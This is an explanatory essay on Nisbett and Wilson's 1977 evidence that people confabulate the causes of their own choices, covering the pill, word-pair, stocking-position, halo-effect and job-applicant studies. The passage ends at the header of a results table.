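# Do People Know Their Own Preferences? Nisbett and Wilson's Evidence on Introspection and What Came After

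## What does it mean to know your own preferences?

People know their own preferences to the extent that they can tell what they want, why they want it, and whether they will still like it once they have it. Psychologists, philosophers and economists all study how well people can do this. Much practical work assumes that people have this knowledge and can report it. Market researchers ask buyers why they chose one detergent over another, pollsters ask voters what they like about a candidate, and developers of AI systems ask people which of two answers they prefer.

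Nisbett and Wilson, two social psychologists at the University of Michigan, challenged part of that assumption in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). They argued from a series of experiments that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, and that when people explain themselves, they name causes that seem plausible. This claim is narrower than is often assumed, as an ordinary choice can show.

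### One purchase, four kinds of knowledge

A shopper tries on four jackets hanging in a row and buys the green one at the right-hand end. When a friend asks about it, she says that she liked it best, that she chose it because it was warm, that warmth mattered about twice as much to her as price, and that she will be happy with it all winter. Any one of these claims could be false even if the other three were true.

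"I liked the green one best" reports a present preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, which means that it concerns value rather than fact, belongs to somebody, and ranks one thing against another. The speaker can know that she prefers green to the other three without having made up her mind between navy and brown. She may already prefer one of those two and need only a moment's thought to realize it. Or she may have no preference between them to know. Thinking it over could then as easily put navy ahead as brown, and whatever she answers will create a preference.

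Someone can also know which of any two options she prefers and still have no favourite. In an example that the encyclopedia takes from Schumm, a person compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers the first box to the second for its red ball, the second to the third for its green ball, and the third to the first for its blue ball. In each comparison, the other two colours tie. She may be perfectly clear about all three comparisons, but she has no favourite box, because for each box there is another she prefers.

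"Because it was warm" is a causal report, a statement of what caused her own choice. It implies that she would not have bought the green jacket if the lining had been thinner and everything else the same. She can't observe what would have happened in that case any more than anyone else can. An experimenter can approximate it by offering the same jackets to many shoppers and changing one thing at a time, the lining for some and the order on the rail for others. If people favour whatever hangs at the right-hand end, which psychologists call a position effect, then position could have influenced our shopper without her noticing. But the experiment yields an average over many shoppers, and we can't tell from that average what influenced this one.

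Her remark about warmth and price concerns attribute weights, that is, how much each feature counted. The simplest model treats the value of a jacket as a weighted sum:

$$V = w_1 \times \text{warmth} + w_2 \times \text{cheapness} + w_3 \times \text{fit}$$

The shopper might be right that warmth and price both influenced her choice but wrong about how much each mattered. A single purchase isn't enough to determine the weights, so researchers estimate them from many of a person's judgements, usually by regression, and compare them with the weights the person states. A claim that one factor mattered "twice as much" as another also can't be checked without a scale, because there is no natural way to equate a degree of warmth with a pound of price.

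Her last claim, about the winter, is an affective forecast, or a prediction of how she will feel. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010) points out that you cannot know by introspection alone that you will feel depressed if your candidate loses in November, though you may know what you feel now when you imagine the loss. Likewise, the shopper can know by introspection that the thought of wearing the jacket in February pleases her, but not what February will be like or how soon she will stop noticing the jacket.

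Until around 1900, economists largely held that preferring one thing to another meant getting more pleasure from it. Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure pleasure, and that social scientists should make do with rankings. His argument treated preference as a basic concept rather than defining it by pleasure, which left open whether people enjoy what they prefer.

### Stated and revealed preference

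A stated preference is what a person says she wants or likes. A revealed preference is what her choices imply she wants, given a model of how she chooses. If a shopper takes a green jacket when she can see a brown one beside it, an observer infers that she ranks green at least as high as brown. If she comes back a week later and takes the brown one when both are available, the observer has to conclude that she is indifferent between them, that her taste has changed, or that the model was wrong.

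Inferring from the purchase that she likes green depends heavily on the model. The observer assumes that she noticed all four jackets, that she was buying for herself, and that the order on the rail made no difference. If she took the green jacket because it hung at the end, the observer attributes to her a taste she does not have. Choices need interpreting, just as her words do, and can mislead in their own way, so they are not a neutral standard for judging what she says.

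In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson made a more radical proposal, to define preference by choice and drop mental states altogether. On that definition, knowing your preferences would mean little more than knowing what you have chosen. Economists have largely not followed him, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Samuelson may later have changed his mind. But Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find behaviourism still influential in revealed preference theory. They defend the opposite view, that preferences are real phenomena on a par with the electrons of physics. On a view like theirs, a person can have a preference and misreport it, and the evidence on self-knowledge makes most sense if preferences are understood that way.

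### Three ways to find out

If the shopper does have a preference, and something caused it, she could learn about the preference or its cause in more than one way.

One way a person can know her own preferences is through introspective access, which is knowledge of her mental states or processes that she does not infer from her behaviour or from general theory. Philosophers disagree about what this involves. Most accept that introspection gives knowledge only of one's own mind, and only of the present or very recent past. Many add that it must be direct and must detect a state that already existed.

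A person could also learn her preferences by watching what she does. In the encyclopedia's example, she might work out that she likes Thai food from how often she drives across town to get it. The social psychologist Daryl Bem built this idea into self-perception theory in the late 1960s and early 1970s. He held that people learn their own attitudes partly by observing their behaviour and the circumstances in which it occurs, and that when inner cues are weak or ambiguous, they are in much the same position as an onlooker. Someone who freely praises a policy has some reason to think that she believes what she says, but she would learn little about her opinion if she had been paid a large fee to say it.

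Bem and a colleague, H. K. McConnell, tested a consequence of the theory in a 1970 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe. Researchers already knew that people who write an essay against their own view, and who believe they chose freely to write it, tend to shift towards the view in the essay. Bem and McConnell measured participants' opinions, had some of them write such essays a week later, and then asked them all what they had thought the week before. Control participants remembered accurately. The essay writers had changed their opinions substantially but reported that they had held the new ones all along.

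This is good evidence that an attitude can change without any feeling of change, but weaker evidence for Bem's account of how it changes. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance predicts the same shift. According to Festinger, acting against one's opinion without a good reason is uncomfortable, and changing the opinion relieves the discomfort. If this happens outside awareness, the writers' memories would look the same. The writers could correctly state their new opinion, but they did not know that it was new.

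The last way relies on general causal theories, which are beliefs people already hold about what kinds of things cause what kinds of responses. The shopper already knows that people buy jackets to keep warm. When her friend asks why she bought this one, she can answer from that knowledge without consulting her memory of the choice. Her answer may well be correct, but a stranger who had never been in the shop could have given it too. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people produce most causal reports this way, even when the reports feel like direct observation.

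Some writers extend the idea from the causes of mental states to the states themselves. The developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik pointed out that children cannot attribute a past false belief to themselves any earlier than to somebody else, even when an experimenter corrected the belief only a moment before. She concluded that people apply a theory of mind to themselves and are too practised at it to notice. The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people know their own beliefs and desires in the way they know other people's, though he exempts inner speech and mental images. If he is right, even "I like the green one best" is an interpretation. The evidence remains in dispute, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says the view that people know their own minds only as they know others' is probably unsustainable, because a person sitting still and silent can draw some conclusions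 about her own mind that no onlooker could.

### Sincere explanations with nothing behind them

An answer drawn from general theory can be sincere but wrong. Confabulation means giving a sincere but ill-founded explanation of one's own choice or behaviour, and the starkest cases come from neurology. Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain. If an experimenter flashes a picture to the left of where a patient is looking after this surgery, the information reaches only the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand but in most people cannot produce speech.

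Michael Gazzaniga, who worked with these "split-brain" patients from the 1960s, describes the best-known test in *The Split Brain Revisited* (*Scientific American*, 1998). The experimenters showed a snow scene to a patient's right hemisphere and a bird's foot to the left. The patient then chose sensible matches from a set of small pictures, pointing to a shovel with the left hand and a chicken with the right. The left hemisphere, which controlled speech, had not seen the snow scene. When the experimenters asked why the left hand was pointing to the shovel, the patient replied at once that the shovel was for cleaning out a chicken shed.

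*A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) describes an even simpler case from these studies, which Joseph LeDoux ran with Gazzaniga. The experimenters flashed the command "stand up" to a patient's right hemisphere. He stood, and when they asked him why, he said he had needed to stretch. Drawing on Festinger, the researchers proposed that the patient finds it unpleasant when his body does something he did not start, and that giving a reason relieves the discomfort.

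The separation between the hemispheres is less clean than the classic account implies. *Visual integration across fixation*, an experimental study of a patient known as DDC, cites growing evidence that split-brain patients can detect and locate objects anywhere in the visual field, whether they respond in words or with either hand. These patients' speaking hemisphere had also lost its usual supply of information. Their answers prove that someone with no access to the real cause can give a fluent, immediate and honest explanation, but not that people with intact brains do the same when explaining their choice of a jacket. Gazzaniga dated the discovery to almost twenty years before 1998, and Nisbett and Wilson cited no split-brain work, so they had to make their case with ordinary participants.

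### What psychologists believed before 1977

By the mid-1970s, several leading cognitive psychologists doubted that people could observe their own thinking. George Miller wrote in 1962 that what appears in consciousness is "the result of thinking, not the process of thinking". Ulric Neisser made the same claim in 1967 about the processes that construct perceptions, and thought it seemed to fit the higher mental processes too. George Mandler went furthest in 1975, when he included emotional appraisals and the systems that produce action among the things that never reach awareness.

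Miller's favourite illustration was the question "What is your mother's maiden name?" People asked how they came up with the name can usually say only that it just came to them. Nisbett and Wilson put the question to an acquaintance who thought he could explain how he got the answer. He said he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which happened to be his mother's maiden name. But the uncle's name was just another result, and he hadn't explained how it came to mind.

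Nisbett and Wilson were sympathetic to these writers but unimpressed by their evidence, because none of the three had cited data on judgement or choice. These writers had based their confidence on research on perception and memory, where the claim is easy to accept, since nobody expects a person to know how much she relied on converging lines to judge a distance. Nisbett and Wilson called it "a substantial leap" to extend the claim to choosing a job or liking a person. People who fall silent when asked about the maiden name also answer fluently when asked why they like a friend. The older view didn't explain where those answers come from, or why they would sometimes be right, as seemed likely.

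Meanwhile, social scientists kept asking people why they married or divorced, moved house or went to graduate school. A few social psychologists wanted to abandon deceptive experiments and simply ask participants how they would think and respond in a given situation. Nisbett and Wilson challenged this habit of asking why and set out to supply the missing data.

Late in their paper, Nisbett and Wilson grant that a person knows her own history, what she is attending to and what she is sensing, and that she knows her own emotions, evaluations and plans at least quantitatively better than an observer does. In *Testing the construct validity of competing measurement approaches to probed mind-wandering reports*, Kane, Smeekens and colleagues (2021) complain that many sceptics about introspection forget that people can be wrong about why they feel something without being wrong about what they feel.

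Nisbett and Wilson conceded only that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than an outsider does, and they put the word "knowledge" in quotation marks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a stronger view to them than they stated, that people can know their attitudes with near certainty. Elsewhere in the same paper, they argued that participants sometimes failed to report a response at all, including changes in how painful or frightening they found something, when their behaviour or bodies had plainly changed. This is hard to square with their concession, and they did not fully reconcile the two.

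Still, Nisbett and Wilson's position is clear enough in outline to apply to the shopper. They would take her word over a stranger's guess about whether she likes the green jacket best. But before accepting that she bought it for its warmth, they would want to know whether the stranger, given only a description of the jackets, would have guessed her reason just as well.

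## What did Nisbett and Wilson find?

Nisbett and Wilson used two kinds of evidence. They reviewed experiments that psychologists had run for other purposes and collected what the participants had said about their own behaviour. Then they ran a series of small studies in which they changed one feature of a situation, measured whether the change affected people's responses, and asked the people whether it had.

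In most of this research, experimenters randomly assigned people to different versions of a situation. If the groups then reliably behaved differently, something about the versions had caused the difference, and the experimenters could compare that cause with the ones people reported.

### Pills that did nothing

In 1966 Nisbett and Stanley Schachter asked people to take a series of steadily stronger electric shocks. Beforehand, they gave some participants a placebo and warned that it would cause palpitations, irregular breathing, trembling hands and butterflies in the stomach, the symptoms people most often report when shocked. Nisbett and Schachter expected this group to attribute their symptoms to the pill and therefore tolerate stronger shocks. The group took four times as much current as participants who could attribute their symptoms only to the shocks.

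An experimenter then interviewed the pill group, starting with open questions and becoming more specific. When asked why he had taken more shock than average, a typical participant said he didn't know, then suggested that he might have got used to shocks while building radios as a boy. He said he had been too worried about the shocks to think about the pill. Only 3 of the 12 participants said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When the experimenter explained the hypothesis, participants typically found it interesting and thought it probably applied to many people, though not to themselves.

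Michael Storms and Nisbett ran a similar experiment on insomniacs in 1970. They told some that a bedtime pill would make them alert, warm and short of breath, and told others that it would calm them. They predicted the reverse of an ordinary placebo effect. People who expected the pill to keep them awake could blame it for their restlessness and stop worrying, while people who expected it to calm them would conclude that their troubles must be very bad if they still felt restless. The first group reported falling asleep 28% faster than on earlier nights, and the second reported taking 42% longer. When asked why, people in the first group said that sleep came more easily late in the week, that an exam had gone well, or that things were going better with a girlfriend. The second group gave equally ordinary reasons for sleeping badly. Almost everyone insisted that they had forgotten about the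 pill once they had taken it.

The sleep times were self-reports too, so the conclusion that participants didn't know why they fell asleep when they did depends on their knowing when they fell asleep. Participants may also have failed to mention the supposed reasoning because they never did any. Nisbett and Wilson allowed for this. Even if psychologists were wrong about the reasoning, the instructions about the pill were still what separated the groups, and most participants left the pill out of their explanations.

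Researchers had rarely published interviews like these, so Nisbett and Wilson asked two prominent dissonance researchers, Elliot Aronson and Philip Zimbardo, whether they had questioned their own participants. Both had, and both recalled similar answers. In one of Zimbardo's experiments, people had agreed to eat a grasshopper, and a typical explanation was that eating one was no big deal.

### Changes that went unreported

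In some experiments participants did not even report the response they were supposed to explain. Zimbardo and his colleagues gave people painful shocks during a learning task and then asked them to go through it again. They told some that the research was important and needed the shocks, and others only that the experimenter was curious. Those given the weaker reason learned better the second time, and their skin reacted less to the shocks, as if they had persuaded themselves that the shocks didn't hurt much. Yet they did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful.

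Valins and Ray had people who were afraid of snakes listen to a rhythmic sound and told them, falsely, that it was their own heartbeat. The sound sped up when they saw a slide announcing a shock, but never when they saw slides of snakes. These participants later went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sound was meaningless. But when asked directly about their fear of snakes, they did not report being less afraid.

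In most of the comparable experiments that Nisbett and Wilson could find, participants' behaviour or bodily reactions changed but their ratings did not change significantly. Two studies had published the correlation between ratings and behaviour, and in both it was nil. Nisbett and Wilson wrote to the other investigators, but only three still had the data, and those correlations were also close to zero. Because the remaining studies did not report the correlation, Nisbett and Wilson suspected that it wasn't positive in those either. This suspicion is reasonable, but it rests on only five correlations, and a crude rating scale could miss a real change in feeling.

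The evidence on opinions is more striking. In 1973 George Goethals and Richard Reckman found that students misremembered their old opinions as their new ones, as Bem and McConnell's essay writers had. They first surveyed high school students on 30 social issues, including busing, which meant transporting children between schools to integrate them racially. A week or two later they put the students into groups of three who agreed about busing, and added a fourth student who was secretly working for the experimenters and had prepared arguments for the other side. Students who had opposed busing became much less opposed, and most of those who had supported it came to oppose it.

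Goethals and Reckman then asked the students what they had originally thought, and warned them that the answers would be checked against the first survey. Students who had not taken part in a discussion remembered their views accurately. The former supporters of busing remembered opposing it, and remembered stronger opposition than the original opponents did. No student said the discussion had changed his position. Embarrassment is unlikely to explain these answers, because the warning gave anyone who remembered his old opinion good reason to admit it.

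### A swinging cord and a silent crowd

In a 1931 experiment on the source of an idea, Norman Maier hung two cords from the ceiling of a cluttered laboratory, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. After they found the easy solutions, he told them to find another. Once they had been stuck for several minutes, Maier, who had been wandering around the room, casually set one of the cords swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, people tied a weight to one cord, swung it like a pendulum, and caught it while holding the other.

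When Maier asked people where the idea had come from, they said that it had just dawned on them or that it was the only thing left to try. A psychology professor described images of monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly under a third mentioned the swinging cord. But Maier had also shown some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the useful one. He had established that the useless hint did not help anyone solve the problem, yet everyone who saw it said that it had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. So even the people who correctly named the useful hint may have named it because it was the only likely candidate.

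Bibb Latané and John Darley had found in many experiments that people are less likely to help somebody in distress when there are more witnesses. For example, someone who hears what sounds like an epileptic seizure in the next room is less likely to rush in if others can hear it too. In every experiment, they asked participants "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly" whether the other people had affected what they did, and participants kept saying no. Latané and Darley also described the experiments to people who had not taken part, who also expected the number of bystanders to make no difference.

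Participants in these experiments knew that the cord had moved or that others were present. Sometimes people can't report the stimulus at all. In 1975 W. R. Wilson had people follow a voice in one ear while he played sequences of tones in the other. Afterwards they said they had heard no tones, and they could not tell the sequences he had played from new ones, but they liked the old ones better. People who don't know they have heard a tune before can't give that as their reason for liking it.

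Nisbett and Wilson recognised that critics could discount much of this evidence. Research on perception without awareness was still controversial, and many of the dissonance experiments relied on elaborate deception. Maier had used only one type of puzzle, which people may find hard to put into words, and people don't like to admit that a crowd kept them from helping. So Nisbett and Wilson studied more routine judgements, used little deception, and kept threats to participants' self-esteem to a minimum. They also made sure that participants knew what they had seen and how they had responded.

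### How the authors chose their cases

Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. They wanted influences that people would fail to notice, and irrelevant details that people would think had influenced them. By their own account, most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and many that they expected to be irrelevant did. Their predictions of the effects were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

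This answers the suspicion that Nisbett and Wilson rigged the results, but it does not make their situations a fair sample of daily life. They describe their participants as "virtually never accurate", but that result applies only to these tasks and does not show how often people are wrong about their reasons in general.

People sometimes denied real influences and sometimes reported influences that were absent. To show the first kind of error, an experimenter has to find an effect that people then deny. Showing the second requires establishing that there was no effect, which is harder because a small study can miss a small effect.

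### Real influences that people denied

In the first study, 81 male students memorized a list of word pairs. Nisbett and Wilson had chosen some of the pairs to prompt particular answers later. For example, they expected students who had just learned "ocean–moon" to be more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. All eight cues worked, and on average they doubled the share of students who gave the target word, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned one when they explained their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mothers used it, or that they liked the box.

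Those explanations may still have been true. If 20% of students say "Tide" with the cue and 10% say it without, about half of the cued students who said it would have done so anyway. Others may have needed both the cue and a mother who used Tide. Nisbett and Wilson conceded that, in their studies generally, the factor they changed may often have been necessary for a response but not sufficient, and that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more.

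When the experimenters asked directly about the word pairs, about a third of the students said that the pairs had probably had an effect. To judge whether this was real awareness, Nisbett and Wilson calculated an "awareness ratio" for each target word:

$$\text{awareness ratio} = \frac{\text{number who reported an influence}}{\text{estimated number who were influenced}}$$

They estimated the ratio's denominator, the number of students influenced, by subtracting the number who gave the target word without a cue from the number who gave it with one. Suppose 40 students learn "ocean–moon" and 8 of them say "Tide", while 4 of another 40 who never saw the pair say it. The pair has influenced about 4 students. If 6 say it influenced them, the ratio is 150%, and about 2 of the 6 must be wrong.

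The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244%. For some words, nobody reported an influence that did exist, and for others, far more people reported an influence than could have been influenced. Even a ratio of 100% would not prove awareness, because the people who reported an influence might not be the ones who had been influenced. Some of the spread must be due to chance. With 81 students and an average rise of ten percentage points, a typical cue can't have influenced more than about eight people, so one or two different answers would change the ratio a lot. Another result, which doesn't depend on the ratio, is that the cues students credited most were, if anything, slightly less effective than the others. If students could have observed the cues' effects on them, they should have given the more effective cues more credit.

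Nisbett and Wilson found their most famous result by accident. They had set up what looked like consumer surveys in shops to study how the smell of clothes affects people's opinion of them. That attempt failed, but they noticed that when passers-by judged which of four garments in a row was the best quality, they chose the one at the right-hand end disproportionately often. In one study 378 people judged nightgowns, and in another 52 people judged nylon stockings. In the stockings study, people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left.

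Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. When the interviewer asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered, usually with a worried glance that suggested they thought they had misunderstood the question or were "dealing with a madman". Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that some of them may have suspected the truth and not wanted to look foolish.

The four pairs of stockings were identical, but Nisbett and Wilson describe the garments in the other study as "four different nightgowns". Retellings sometimes mix up the two studies. PsyBlog's *What We Don’t Know About Shopping, Reading, Watching TV and Judging People*, for example, says the nightgowns were identical too. Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani, in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, mention identical goods only for the stockings.

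The four pairs of stockings were equally sheer, so a shopper who said hers was the sheerest was wrong. A shopper who praised the fabric of a nightgown could have been right about the fabric, and even right that it influenced her choice. The 1977 paper does not state whether the nightgowns changed places between shoppers. If they did not, a popular nightgown at the right-hand end would look just like a position effect. The stockings are therefore the clearer case, although far fewer people judged them. Philosophers still argue about them, and *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) is devoted to the "stocking case".

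Why people favoured the right-hand end is uncertain. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that shoppers look along a row from left to right and wait to choose until they have seen most of it. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that people take what is nearest the hand they use, because in a mock shop right-hand users took 62% of their items from the far right and left-hand users took 63% from the far left. Either habit is unrelated to the quality of the stockings, which the interviewer had asked about.

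### The warm and the cold teacher

Nisbett and Wilson thought their most remarkable demonstration was a study of the halo effect, the tendency for an overall opinion of a person to influence judgements of their particular traits. *The Halo Effect* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives the full account. They filmed two interviews with the same college instructor, a Belgian who spoke English with a French accent. He was friendly and enthusiastic in one, but in the other he was cold and said he set weekly quizzes because he could not trust students to do the reading. Each of 118 students watched one interview and rated how much they would like him as a teacher and how appealing they found his appearance, mannerisms and accent.

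Students who saw the warm version of the teacher rated their liking for him at an average of 5.48 on an eight-point scale, and those who saw the cold version rated it at 3.18. Most of the warm group found his looks appealing, while most of the cold group found them irritating. The groups split in much the same way over his mannerisms. About half of the warm group liked his accent, but the great majority of the cold group found it irritating.

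The instructor might have smiled more when he was being nice. To check, Nisbett and Wilson showed both films without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms barely differed between the two versions. The silent films couldn't show whether he also softened his accent in the warm interview, a possibility Nisbett and Wilson raised themselves, so the result for accent is less secure than those for appearance and mannerisms.

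They then asked 34 of the original students whether liking or disliking the teacher had affected their ratings of his traits. Most said it had not. One woman protested that she had judged his appearance before he began to speak. The experimenters asked another 56 students the reverse question, whether his traits had affected how much they liked him. Those who had seen the cold version said his looks, mannerisms and accent had all made them like him less. The students had the direction of influence backwards, because the experimenters had varied only how likeable he was.

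Nisbett and Wilson noted that the cold group could have been partly right. If the man's looks and accent were unattractive in themselves, they might have lowered everyone's liking for him, and the warm group would have failed to notice. The warm group's answers were also more mixed than Nisbett and Wilson implied in the longer paper. They wrote that the group denied any influence of his traits on their liking, but for mannerisms and accent, roughly equal numbers said that the trait had raised their liking, lowered it, or made no difference. The average was near zero even though most of these students had claimed some influence.

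Nisbett and Wilson also argued that a halo effect requires ignorance, because people who noticed that their dislike of a man was spoiling their view of his face would correct for it. But someone might know she is biased and still find the face irritating. The students' denials are better evidence that they did not know their dislike was affecting their judgment.

### Influences that people reported but nobody could detect

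In an unpublished study, Eugene Borgida, Nisbett and Amos Tversky asked 60 students to guess how University of Michigan students behave on average in three different experiments. Some first learned what one "randomly chosen" participant had done, which could act as an anchor, a starting value that pulls an estimate towards it. In some cases this figure had an enormous effect on their guesses, and in others it had none or even pushed them slightly away. But these students always said they had relied on it moderately. They therefore made both kinds of error, overstating the figure's influence when they had ignored it and understating it when they had relied on it heavily.

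Another 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby while washing her. Nisbett and Wilson removed a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies, a physical description of the baby from others, and both from a third set. The cuts made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact, and the average ratings differed by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who read the crib passage said it increased the impact. Two thirds of those who read the description of the baby thought it had some effect, and most of those said it made the scene more powerful. Students whose copies lacked the passages predicted almost exactly the effects the others reported.

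Some students who said that a passage had moved them could still have been right. The description of the baby might have made the scene more painful for some readers and distracted others, so that the effects cancelled out in the average. That is less plausible for the crib, because nearly all the students agreed about it, and the few who disagreed would have had to feel much less to offset the rest. Nisbett and Wilson raised a different worry about their null results, demand characteristics, which are cues in an experiment from which participants can infer the expected answer. Participants can feel that "nothing" is the wrong answer when a researcher picks out one paragraph and asks how it affected them.

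The same worry applies to a study in which 90 students watched a short documentary about poor Jews in large cities. Some watched while a power saw ran in the hall outside, and others watched with the projector out of focus. Neither problem detectably affected how interesting or moving they found the film, or how much they sympathized with its main character. The experimenter then apologized for the conditions and asked whether they had affected the ratings. Of the students who had heard the saw, 55% said it had lowered at least one of their ratings. Only 27% of those who saw the blurred film said the same about the focus, so most of that group were right. Nisbett and Wilson called this their only demonstration of reasonably good accuracy. The apology was the same in both conditions, so it can't by itself explain why more students blamed the noise.

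In the last of these studies, 75 male students read the plan of an experiment with intense electric shocks and predicted how much shock they would take. Some read a version promising that the shocks would do "no permanent damage", and the others read one without this promise. The promise had no effect on the predictions, but most students who read it said it had affected theirs, and more than 80% of those who said so reported that it had made them willing to take more. Students who had not read it thought it would have affected them in the same way.

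These findings don't show that people can never observe how they reach a judgement. Nisbett and Wilson granted that testing such a claim would require interrupting people in the middle of a judgement, after warning them to watch their own thinking and coaching them in how to do it. Their own participants received no such warning or coaching. They made an ordinary judgement, and within seconds or minutes a stranger asked what had caused it.

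## Where do people's explanations of themselves come from?

When the experimenters described Nisbett and Wilson's word-pair study to people who had not taken part, those people tended to credit the same pairs with influencing responses as the students who had memorized them, and were no better at picking out the effective ones. These outsiders could not observe the participants' thoughts, so their wrong answers must have had another source. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that the participants' wrong answers probably came from the same source. They proposed that both groups had asked themselves what usually causes that kind of response.

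### Judging what makes a plausible cause

On this theory, people answer the question "why?" in two steps. First, some possible causes come to mind, usually things that stood out at the time or that the question brings up. Then they judge how plausible each one is as a cause of what they did, and report the most plausible. They do not consult a memory of how they reached their judgement, and Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people rarely even try.

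The beliefs behind these plausibility judgements come from several sources. Some are explicit rules, so a driver knows that he stopped because the light changed. Others are things that everyone in a culture picks up without being taught, such as that flowers put people in a good mood, or that a ballplayer praises an aftershave for the money. A person may also have noticed a pattern in his own life, like the golfer who is always grouchy when he fails to break 100. Nisbett and Wilson put little trust in such observations, because Loren and Jean Chapman had shown that people overlook strong correlations they have no reason to expect, and see nonexistent ones that their theories predict. If none of these sources helps, people can fall back on similarity of meaning and choose a cause that has the same associations as the response.

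Nisbett and Wilson compared the way people explain their own behaviour to a shortcut that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had found in judgements of probability. To decide whether a man is likely to be a librarian, people compare him with their stereotype of librarians and ignore how few librarians there are. Something similar may have happened to the people in Maier's two-cord experiment who credited the useless hint. A weight twirling on a cord looks like a more obvious source for the idea of tying a weight to a cord than a swinging cord does.

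The causal theories can be correct. People do like stockings for being sheer, but the shoppers mistakenly used this to explain a choice between identical pairs.

In Nisbett and Wilson's example, someone asks a man why he enjoyed a party, and he answers, "I liked the people at the party." Nisbett and Wilson suspect that he asked himself why people enjoy parties in general and came up with the obvious answer, though he may feel that he is remembering what gave him pleasure. He then quickly checked that his six worst enemies weren't there, and confidently credited the guests. A stranger could have offered the same reason, lacking only the knowledge of who his enemies are. The man knows who was there and how he feels about them, but that knowledge doesn't tell him what made the party enjoyable.

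The example illustrates how little private information a convincing explanation requires. But it is imaginary, so it can't show that people really explain themselves this way. The man might remember a particular conversation that cheered him up.

### When people should be right, and when wrong

The theory predicts a correct answer when the real cause comes easily to mind, is plausible, and has few plausible rivals. If a stranger walks up to a man, hits him and walks away, the victim will correctly say that he dislikes the stranger because of the blow.

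Nisbett and Wilson used the same reasoning to explain research that seemed to count against them. In these experiments, people said whatever words came to mind, and they produced more words of a certain kind, such as plural nouns, when an experimenter murmured "uh huh" or "good" after each one. Early researchers reported that their participants had no idea why, but later ones questioned participants at length and found that everyone who had learned the pattern could also describe it. Nisbett and Wilson pointed out that the murmuring was virtually the only thing that happened in the room, and that approval is a very plausible reason for saying more of something. In 1969 Rosenfeld and Baer disguised the connection by letting the participant believe he was the experimenter, while the person he took to be the participant secretly rewarded him. Even under extensive questioning, nobody reported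 noticing the connection.

Errors should be most common where the real cause seems too trivial or odd to mention, such as an item's position in a row or the size of whatever a person looked at just before. People also tend to expect large effects to have large causes. The insomniacs whom Storms and Nisbett interviewed blamed stress or chronic anxiety and overlooked an overheated room or a cigarette just before bed. Other causes seldom come to mind. A man may correctly sense that an acquaintance dislikes him from the fact that she never does anything friendly, but when asked for his reason, he will look for something she did. Her tone of voice and posture may also shape his opinion of her, but he has few words for them and will more easily remember what she said.

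People's explanations should become less accurate and more stereotyped as time passes, because they forget what was present and fill the gap with what would normally have been there. Nisbett and Wilson offered most of these predictions as speculation, but researchers soon tested the one about delay.

### Why it feels like looking inward

When people judge which explanation of themselves is plausible, they do not feel that they are making a judgement. The man at the party would say that he simply knows why he had a good time. Nisbett and Wilson explain this mainly by arguing that people have a great deal of private knowledge about themselves and do not notice its limits. People can also mistake an intermediate result of their thinking for the process itself, as did the man who recalled his uncle's surname and perhaps the professor who pictured monkeys during Maier's puzzle.

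Experience seldom shows people that their explanations of themselves are wrong. An insomniac who blames stress can always find something stressful in his life. If he sleeps well in his worst week, he can decide that the strain finally exhausted him. Nisbett and Wilson added that people prefer to believe they know their own minds because the thought that a well-informed outsider might know them equally well is frightening.

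Nisbett and Wilson also predicted when people would feel certain of their explanations. Confidence should be high when the possible causes are few, memorable, plausible and familiar, whether or not they had any effect. Experiments can test this prediction, but Nisbett and Wilson supported it with what they acknowledged was an appeal to introspection, asking readers whether anything else seemed to explain their own moments of certainty.

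### An applicant who spilled her coffee

If people explain themselves from general theories, they should be no more accurate than strangers who hold the same theories. To test this, Nisbett and Nancy Bellows asked women to read the long file of an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre, including a letter of recommendation and a report of her interview. They varied five things independently. Four were facts about the applicant that some copies of the file included and others left out: she was physically attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled a cup of coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident. For the fifth, the experimenters told some readers that they would meet this applicant and others that they would meet a different one.

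Each reader rated how much she liked the applicant and how sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant seemed. Then she reported how each factor she had encountered had influenced each rating. Observers read no file. They considered only a bare description, such as "Suppose you knew that someone was quite physically attractive", and said how it would influence their ratings. Both groups rated these influences on seven-point scales from a large increase to a large decrease.

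Nisbett and Bellows expected readers to be accurate about intelligence, because everyone shares clear ideas about what should count as a sign of it. They picked the other combinations "with malice aforethought". Social psychologists had already found, for instance, that people rate someone more favourably when they expect to meet them, though few would think of that as a reason for their opinion.

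To measure accuracy, Nisbett and Bellows calculated each factor's real effect on a rating. The spilled coffee's effect, for example, was the average rating from women who had read about the spill minus the average from women who had not. They then correlated the five real effects with the five average reports. They did the same with readers' and observers' reports. The table adds 95% confidence intervals for readers' accuracy, based on the published correlations.

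| Judgement | Readers' reports and observers' reports | Readers' reports and real effects | 95% interval for readers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
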